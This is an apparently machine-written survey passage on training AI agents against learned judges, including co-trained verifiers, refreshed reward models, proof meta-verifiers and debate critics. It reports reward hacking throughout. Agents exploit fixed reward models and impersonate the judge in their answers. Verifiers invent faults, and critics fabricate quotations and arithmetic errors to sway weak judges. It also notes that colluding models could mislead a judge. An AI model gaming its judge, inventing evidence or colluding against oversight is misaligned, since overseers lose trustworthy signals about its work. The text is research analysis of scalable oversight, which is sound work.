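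The verifier received 40 updates before the agent's training began, and then the agent received three updates for each verifier update. Early in training, most of the agent's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. The researchers fixed this by weighting each case by one over the square root of the number of cases with the same label. In a batch with 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, the wrong ones then have 3 times as much total influence as the correct ones instead of 9 times.

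The table compares agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model for 200 updates. Each figure is the percentage of problems an agent solved on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | Answer key only | Answer key and co-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The doubling on AIME 2025 means the agent solved six of 30 problems instead of three. The gains on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are more reliable because those sets are much larger, and two other training algorithms gave similar results. With the verifier, the agent needed 60 updates to match what the other agent achieved in 200. The actual saving is smaller because the verifier received 40 early updates and another 20 alongside the agent, bringing the total to 120, and it also has to write out its judgments.

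The verifier also became good at judging individual steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in worked solutions, it scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family and 42.1 for the best step-scoring model of similar size.

The researchers compared the adapting verifier with a frozen one on a much simpler task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter agent joined the last letters of a list of words. With the frozen verifier, the agent made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished behind an agent with no verifier. The agent did best with the adapting verifier. When the researchers froze the agent instead, the verifier soon stopped improving, presumably because it had run out of new mistakes to learn from.

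But the frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start. The experiment shows that a poor judge can be worse than none, but it is only weak evidence about whether an agent would learn to exploit a good one. Freezing a verifier after it had become accurate would have tested that better. *RL Tango*'s agent also beat one trained with PRIME, an earlier method that updates its step-scoring model during training, so some of the advantage must come from something other than co-training. One likely source is the verifier's written reasoning, which PRIME's scorer doesn't produce.

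### Refreshing a judge that can see the answer

Even with an answer key, something has to compare the agent's answer with the key. A rule-based program may fail to match "one half" with 0.5. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a widely used program, Math-Verify, on a benchmark of model answers. Of the 360 answers Math-Verify accepted, 345 were correct, a precision of 96 per cent. But the benchmark contained 549 correct answers, so it missed 37 per cent of them.

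A reward model is more flexible than a rule-based verifier such as Math-Verify. The one in *Cooper* reads the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. It judged 89.4 per cent of the benchmark's answers correctly, compared with 79.9 per cent for Math-Verify. *Cooper* updates the reward model at every training step to keep the agent from exploiting it.

1. The agent writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model's scores are used to train it.
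2. Math-Verify picks out the responses it accepts, and the researchers choose one at random as a positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that it no longer accepts the result.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

This uses the program where it is most reliable, since almost everything it accepts is correct. Its rejections are less reliable, and only 72 per cent of the answers it rejected on the benchmark were wrong. A rewrite that left the answer correct but changed its format could therefore be wrongly used as a negative example, although the instruction to produce a wrong answer should make this uncommon.

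The researchers trained two small models in three ways and tested them on five maths benchmarks. These are the average scores.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Refreshed reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The averages come from the individual benchmark scores. *Cooper* itself lists 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed reward model, which doesn't match them.)

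The agent exploited the fixed reward model, even though that model was given the correct answer. Around step 120, the agent's reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while its accuracy on one of the benchmarks fell from 58 per cent to below 52. With the refreshed model, reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

The reward models' benchmark accuracy did not predict this. The fixed model scored 89.4 per cent, and the refreshed model stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout training. Two judges with almost the same score on a fixed set of answers can differ greatly in how easily an agent exploits them.

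*Cooper* doesn't establish exactly why refreshing works. The negative examples are all rewritten versions of correct responses, so they never include the agent's exploits. One possibility is that the two responses in each pair are so alike that the reward model has to compare their final answers with the correct one, and learns to pay less attention to style.

The refreshed model beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point on each agent, and Hong and colleagues don't report repeating the training runs. If a program is good enough to choose the positive examples, it may also be good enough to supply the reward. Co-training should be more useful where no program can check the work.

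### Grading proofs and the problem of invented faults

Proofs written in ordinary language are hard to check automatically, because there is no final answer to look up and a proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. Proof assistants such as Lean can check an argument with certainty, but only if someone writes it in a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for ordinary-language proofs and then used it to train an agent.

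They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematical competitions, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0. The verifier had to list any faults it found and then predict the grade. As long as it followed the format, its reward was

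1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|.

Training a verifier on known grades rewards it for a correct grade whatever its reasons. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step nine divides by zero. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a valid step four, and also predicts 0, still earns full reward. Shao and colleagues found that their verifier could invent faults in this way. It gained nothing from the agent's failure, but it had to give a reason for a low grade, and the training didn't check whether that reason was true.

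To correct this, mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults described in a criticism exist and whether they justify the predicted grade. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's score. If the meta-verifier gives the complaint about step four a score of 0, the verifier now gets no reward for its correct grade.

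The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But Shao and colleagues measured this rise with the same meta-verifier whose scores they had just used to train the verifier. Some of the rise could come from criticisms that score higher without being better, and the paper gives no expert grades of the new criticisms that would settle the question.

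Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained one proof verifier on its verdicts alone and another on both its verdicts and its reasons. They then tested both on 94 proofs that experts had judged and that neither verifier had trained on. The first caught 67.3 per cent of the flawed proofs and the second 72.1 per cent. The improvement is small and the test used few proofs, but the result suggests that checking the reasons can improve the verdicts too.

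Their results also show that a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the flawed proofs in their full benchmark, but it gave reasons that agreed with the experts' for only 55 per cent. Testing verdicts alone would therefore have greatly overstated its ability to find errors.

### Rewarding the agent for honest self-assessment

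The DeepSeek agent starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs that the verifier grades highly. At first, when the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

They made the assessment part of the reward. For a response in the right format, the agent earns

0.76 × G + 0.24 × (1 − |A − G|) × M,

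where G is the verifier's grade for the proof, A is the grade the agent gives itself, and M is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. The table assumes that M is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Agent's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure is always better than bluffing, but an agent can earn at most 0.24 for a worthless proof. Correctness has to count for more than honesty because a model rewarded for judging its own work accurately can increase that reward by writing work that is obviously wrong. If honesty counted for much more than correctness, this might be the easiest way to score well. Other methods that train one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions carry the same risk. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve problems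 and to compare pairs of its own solutions, and reports up to 8.7 per cent better first-attempt results in programming than ordinary reinforcement learning gives.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the agent's assessment of a proof counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier's. When the verifier misses an error, the agent gets a higher reward for calling the proof correct than for pointing out the error. The agent therefore learns to predict the verifier's verdict, which reliably indicates whether a proof is correct only while the verifier is accurate.

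Self-assessment also lets the agent improve a proof in stages. It writes a proof, lists the faults and tries again, up to eight times in total. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), more attempts led to better average grades. When the agent graded 32 of its own proofs and picked the best, the verifier also scored that proof well above the average. The reward should produce these results, but because the verifier did the grading, they are weak evidence that the proofs were right.

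### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the agent improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The verifier needs new graded proofs, and these take experts longer to grade. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier point out possible faults for the experts to review. They noticed that reviewing a criticism is easier than finding a fault from scratch, and that the meta-verifier's job is to review criticisms. They then automated the whole process.

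1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

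This process replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures.

Repetition helps because a verifier that usually misses a fault may find it occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, 64 analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 proofs. At 1 per cent, they will all miss it about half the time. If the verifier doesn't recognise that kind of fault, no number of analyses will help. Repetition also gives the verifier more chances to invent a fault in a good proof, so the process relies on the meta-verifier to reject false alarms.

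For the hardest competition problems, the researchers used a similar method to search for proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, until one passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds were complete. Mathematicians graded the top proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
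|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two scores reached gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. Because people graded these proofs, the results are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its work.

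The results don't show how much the co-trained verifier contributed. The researchers didn't train a comparison agent against a frozen verifier, and the model also benefited from a strong starting point and a lot of computation during the search. All three competitions took place before the model's release in November 2025, so it may have seen some of the solutions.

### When the labels come from the system

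In the early rounds, mathematicians set the verifier's standard. After the change to automatic labels, a new proof counted as correct if the system couldn't find and confirm a fault in it. These standards agree as long as the system can recognise every important kind of error. When it can't, a flawed proof gets a grade of 1, and the verifier then trains on it as an example of good work. The verifier therefore learns to accept the kinds of error the system misses, and the agent earns reward for proofs that exploit this.

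The meta-verifier offers limited protection because it checks the faults that the verifier reports, not those the verifier misses. After the change to the reward, a single DeepSeek model did both kinds of checking, and the agent started from that model's weights, so the agent and the model checking it are likely to overlook many of the same errors.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest how serious this could be. Their verifier caught 77.0 per cent of flawed proofs and accepted 81.4 per cent of sound ones. They then had it check each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every time. If its mistakes had been independent, fewer than one in 100,000 flawed proofs and only 19 per cent of sound ones would have passed all eight checks. In fact, 15 per cent of flawed proofs and 79 per cent of sound ones did. The extra checks helped, but most of the flawed proofs that the verifier accepted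 on one check passed all eight. DeepSeek's verifier is a different model and had a meta-verifier to help it, so the figures may not apply to it, but repeated checks by one model clearly aren't equivalent to checks by several independent people.

Models trained on labels can also fail to detect errors in the source of those labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with a checker that never rejects a correct answer but examines only the last part of every answer. Answers that exploit this weakness earn the same reward as correct ones, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer correct answers. One of the methods tested uses audits to supply the true labels that the checker can't.

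The most useful audit of proofs would concentrate on those the system has labelled flawless, since these include the errors it missed. If mathematicians read 100 of them after each round and found 2 flawed in one round and 10 in the next, the developer would know that the standard was falling, even if the verifier and meta-verifier agreed about every proof. Mathematicians could grade a separate sample to correct the verifier, which would still take far less of their time than grading every new proof.

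## Adding an opposing critic before a fixed judge

Many tasks have neither an answer key to train a verifier on nor a validator to confirm a critic's complaints. For these tasks, a developer can keep the judge fixed and add a critic to give it more information. The agent answers, the critic attacks the answer, and the judge reads both before deciding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate training, in 2018.

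*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment with language models, used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and told each debater which one to defend. Training the debaters against each other made the judge more accurate, while training a single advocate did not. But a debater defending an assigned answer can't learn to give better ones. In more recent experiments, the agent writes its own answer, so researchers can measure whether its work improves.

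### How an attack changes the reward

The judge votes several times on whether the agent is right. The agent's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of eight votes favour the agent, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

The agent learns from the differences in reward between its answers. Here is an invented example with two answers to the same maths problem.

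| Answer | Reward from the judge alone | Reward after the critic's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plainly written | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrong but confidently written | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Without a critic, a confident wrong answer gets more reward than a correct one, but the critic reverses this by pointing out the bad step. The attack also lowers the correct answer's reward, which does little harm as long as wrong answers lose more. The danger is an attack that works equally well on correct and wrong answers. If both end up with a reward of 0.05, the agent gets no more reward for being correct.

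A critic gets no reward for false complaints when a validator checks each one, but in debate training it can be rewarded for a false complaint that persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment of this kind, accept that the critic may lie. After training, they keep only the agent's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They use the critic to improve that answer, and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible regardless of the truth.

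### Google DeepMind's experiment

The experiment, published in August 2026, used maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems itself. The agent started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results and to train one comparison model.

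A single set of weights played both the agent and the critic, with different prompts. Training worked as follows.

1. The system picks at random which turn to train, the answer or the critique.
2. The model writes any earlier turn once.
3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several versions, and each version leads to its own complete debate.
4. The judge reads each debate eight times and votes.
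5. The training algorithm updates the weights using only the versions written at the chosen turn.

Both players could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. The critic's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable. Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy because only about half of each batch trained the agent's answers.

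Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge accepts an answer half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 with one vote and about 0.18 with eight. But as with the repeated checks by DeepSeek's verifier, more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently.

In the runs without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, declined steadily. The agent had learned to insert commentary written to look like the judge's or the critic's words. About 90 per cent of its answers contained such commentary by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

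With a critic, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The agent still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but Kenton and colleagues didn't see it posing as the judge. These are the peak accuracies on the validation problems.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
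| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The answer key shows roughly how much better the agent could have done with a perfect judge of final answers. The share of that shortfall that the critic made up is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45.

This 45 per cent figure is very uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. Taking the intervals at face value, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 per cent. Even that range is too narrow, because the intervals were calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent, and there was only one run with the answer key.

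The peak figures also make the judge-only method look better than it would be in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find the best moment in each run, but a developer without an answer key would probably train past the peak. With a critic, the stopping point matters much less, and this stability is probably worth more than the extra two points of accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the peak was higher. They suggest that when the judge stays accurate for longer, the agent keeps learning mathematics instead of persuasion.

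When the researchers ran a smaller experiment with only a fifth of the training problems, the agent that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the reward of the agent that learned from the judge fell less. Tricks that fool the judge seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. If so, a fairly small number of prompts where the judge is easy to fool could affect the agent's behaviour on many other prompts.

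### Checking whether both players are still learning

The win rate in debates is a poor measure of progress. If the agent wins 60 per cent of its debates both early and late in training, the two players may have improved equally or not at all. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which a model from one point in training debates opponents from slightly earlier and later points (5 per cent of the run in either direction). If later agents do better against the same critic, the agent is improving.

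Later agents did better against the same critic until about 40 per cent of the way through the run, when validation accuracy also levelled off. Later critics did better against the same agent for only about the first 25 per cent. After the 40 per cent mark, neither player improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, where each player returns to an old strategy once its opponent can no longer counter it. But they compared only neighbouring points in the run, so they could have missed a slow cycle. Testing late critics against much earlier agents would be a better way to find one.

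To test whether the critic had plateaued early because it had reached the limit of its ability to find errors, the researchers froze the agent and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could learn to recognise many errors but had trouble persuading the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

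The judge's task was difficult partly because it had to rule only on the final answer. Even if the critic shows that a step is invalid, the final answer may still be right, so the judge has to work out the correct answer for itself. The task would be easier if the judge could reject a solution for one bad step.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

A judge that can't solve the problems itself should depend more on the debate. The researchers tested this by switching off the judge's reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. They also let the agent rebut the critic before the judge votes, and gave the rebuttal the same reward as the original solution.

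With the weakened judge, MCC and accuracy both held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in debates without one, and worst with no critic. The rebuttal brought accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had achieved with a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage.

The weakened judge's MCC started lower, but with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues think the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. An inaccurate judge still gives the agent some information if its accuracy holds steady, although the agent will learn more slowly.

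The debates were less encouraging. The critic invented quotations from the agent's solution and falsely claimed that the agent had misread the question. The agent's rebuttals used bold text, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge's short replies focused more on the mathematics than they had without the rebuttal. This may be because the judge can easily check a quotation once the agent points out that it was invented.

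### Telling the agent to get it wrong

In another test, the prompt told the agent to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. With training, it came to ignore this instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. The normal judge again stayed more accurate with a critic than without one.

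With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Training didn't correct this. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge accepted them, and MCC was lower than with an ordinary critic, but the agent's peak accuracy was about the same.

These tests show that the reward can overcome a contrary instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild challenge, and an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than a goal the model learned earlier. The researchers also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Models that already shared a bad goal could cooperate to mislead the judge.

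### Other methods that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several other ways to make the judge harder to exploit. In one, the judge compared two of the agent's solutions and chose the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The agent learned to exploit the judge faster than it did when the judge saw one solution at a time, although the researchers had expected that seeing a correct solution would help the judge find the faults in a wrong one. A likely reason is that when both solutions are wrong, the more persuasive one still earns the full reward.

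They also asked the agent to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Two variants of the debate, one that allowed draws and one with a critic that didn't learn, did no better than leaving out the critic, and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the agent, but these runs were preliminary and they give no figures.

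### How the critic exploits the judge

The word limits were essential to the DeepMind result. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every prompt, because the judge tended to favor the longer argument. The agent's accuracy then collapsed. When a critic wins every debate, every answer gets a reward of about 0, and the agent can't learn which answers are better.

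The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes. It needs only one attack that works on that solution, so the agent has to prepare for every possible attack.

Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they didn't make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its complaints pointed to steps the agent had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

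The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. A second prompt only asked for the strongest case against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt. A developer therefore can't rely on the prompt to keep a critic honest when the reward favours attacking the solution.

A word limit that blocks empty rhetoric may also block a good argument, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think exploitation by the critic is the default outcome of debate training unless the developer restricts the players somehow.

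### A second experiment with a different result

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using harder problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The longest debate format had four turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. The main results come from a single random seed.

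The agent's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. With the Llama judge, training with debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone but worse than training on the answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate without identifying a real error. It also learned to agree with the agent in its first statement and oppose it in its last, when the agent could no longer reply. A stronger judge, another copy of the Qwen model, resisted these attacks for longer but showed the same trend.

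The agent improved even though its judge got worse, probably because the training algorithm compared each solution with others for the same problem. For example, if spurious critiques cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90 to 40 per cent for correct solutions and from 50 to 10 per cent for wrong ones, the judge now rejects most correct work. But a correct solution still receives 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.4 before. The agent can keep learning as long as some of that difference remains.

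The team cautions that they had hoped for a positive result and had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge-only method. They also had no comparison with a critic that didn't learn, so the experiment can't show that training the critic helped.

### Why the results differed

The second team attribute this behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, gets no reward for honesty, and has the last word. The team expect the same behaviour with other models and tasks.

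Kenton and colleagues point to how easy the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and judging them was also easy, so there was little left to learn. They believe this is why the other team handicapped the debaters by limiting their reasoning to 768 tokens. An easy dataset could also directly encourage spurious critiques, because if 90 per cent of solutions are correct, a critic trained to win has to attack correct work nine times out of ten.

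Neither explanation is enough. DeepMind's critic had the same incentive and, in the main experiment, also had the last word, yet the judge stayed accurate. DeepMind's preliminary runs used hard problems but still collapsed when the critic had no length limit. Length may be the most important difference. A statement of 768 tokens can run to more than 500 words, several times the longest limit DeepMind used. The judges also differed, and DeepMind's weakened judge was fooled by bluffs much as the Llama judge was. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is still uncertain.

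The second team suggest repairs that follow from the explanations. Both players could write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't save an attack until the agent has no chance to answer. The critic could also receive a large penalty when the agent can show that a critique is spurious.

The penalty's effect would depend on how reliably the judge could recognise a spurious critique. Suppose attacking a correct solution earns the critic 0.5 on average and conceding earns it 0.1. A penalty of 0.6 makes conceding the better choice only if the judge catches more than two thirds of the spurious attacks. A judge that could do that would already be hard to fool. The agent can't be trusted to decide which critiques are spurious, because it would gain by calling all of them spurious.

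Kenton and colleagues suggest stronger judges, different debate formats, and rules in the judge's prompt about what counts as a fair argument. The second team worries that fixing one trick at a time may only lead the critic to use subtler ones.

### When a critic's argument helps a judge

Training is expensive, so it makes sense to check beforehand whether a critic helps the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training any models. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. Their critic could agree with the agent. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the agent defended its answer without a critic.

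They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. If 60.8 per cent of answers are correct and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60.8 per cent but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because it never catches an error.

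The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of the cases where its verdict was right.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Macro-F1, no critic | Macro-F1, critic | Checking, no critic | Checking, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
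| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped the first three judges and made no clear difference to the other two. In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to help the judge.

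Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the successful pairs, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. This helps training because a false positive rewards the agent for bad work.

Adding a critic helped less when the judge was better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the gain from adding a critic fell from 0.140 to 0.033. The score with a critic barely changed, but the score without one rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also roughly halved the gain. Part of a critic's apparent benefit can therefore come from a weak or badly instructed judge.

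The two conditions fit the data, but with only five pairs they remain a hypothesis. The team later added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and found a benefit in five of eight pairs overall. They also found that a judge that appears to check the critic's claims may often just follow them. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which could explain some of the gap, but the team think much of the judge's behaviour is simply agreeing with the critic.

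The debate researcher Julian Michael objected in a comment on that work that a critic is more like part of a grading system than an opponent if it is free to agree and the other debater can see its reasons. The team accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, but plain accuracy rose too, by about 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs in the table.

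The first objection matters a great deal for training. When a critic can agree, the side it takes is useful information for the judge. Under rewards of r and 1 − r, the critic learns to attack almost everything, so its opposition is no longer informative. The content of its argument can still help, but only if the judge checks it. A judge that simply followed such a critic would reject nearly every answer. The two conditions are therefore a sensible test before training, but a critic and judge that pass may fail later as the critic changes.

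### Whether the critic needs to be trained

DeepMind's preliminary runs suggested that a critic has to learn along with the agent. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result using best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N attempts. For each question, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates. This cost about $500 per question, mostly for writing the debates, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

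With such a large pool, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection without generating anything new. If a solution has rank k among 50, with 50 the highest score, the chance that best-of-n selection picks it is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution has a 2 per cent chance of being picked when n is 1, 18 per cent when n is 10 and 33 per cent when n is 20. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, gives the chance of picking each critique, because a lower score from the judge is better for the critic. The researchers could therefore strengthen the agent's selection without changing the critic's, or the other way round.

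When solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, accuracy on programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic corrected this, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no significant difference to the agent's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and visual puzzles but did harm with formal proofs, where letting the agent think for longer was also more useful than a debate.

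A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques help mainly by making the average score more reliable. A single critique may miss an error or describe it badly, so averaging the scores over many critiques separates good solutions from bad ones more consistently. Picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

One of the group's examples shows that selecting for damage can reward a critique with wrong arithmetic. The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network, and the agent's program used a wrong formula. Two critiques tested the program on a network with a centre and two branches, where it gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first branch and an average of four more to reach the other. The weaker critique also calculated 6 and found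 no fault there, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. The stronger critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. That verdict was right, but the judge evidently didn't notice the critique's own error.

The disagreement with DeepMind may come from the amount of optimisation. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so the agent can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. Over thousands of training updates, the agent can learn tricks that work on many problems, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose them. *RLAC*'s frozen critic became much less useful in this way. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledge that their questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and that their estimates became too noisy to reveal a small benefit. A frozen critic is probably good enough for choosing among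 a few dozen answers. For long training runs, the evidence favours a critic that learns, although DeepMind's direct comparison was preliminary.

### Smaller models, human judges and less checkable work

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a more elaborate game. An agent splits its claim into smaller claims, a second model estimates the probability that each is true, and the agent picks the one whose estimate it expects to be most wrong. In theory, this stops a dishonest agent from hiding an error inside an argument too complicated to check. In practice, the agent learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or the debates became uninformative. Guan and Hou blame the gap between the nearly optimal players the theory assumes and the players training can produce. But their models had only 1 billion parameters and the passages were several thousand words long, so the models' lack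 of ability could explain much of the failure.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of little-known questions about science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges were much more accurate to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The debaters weren't trained for the study, so the results don't show whether people would resist a critic that had learned to exploit them.

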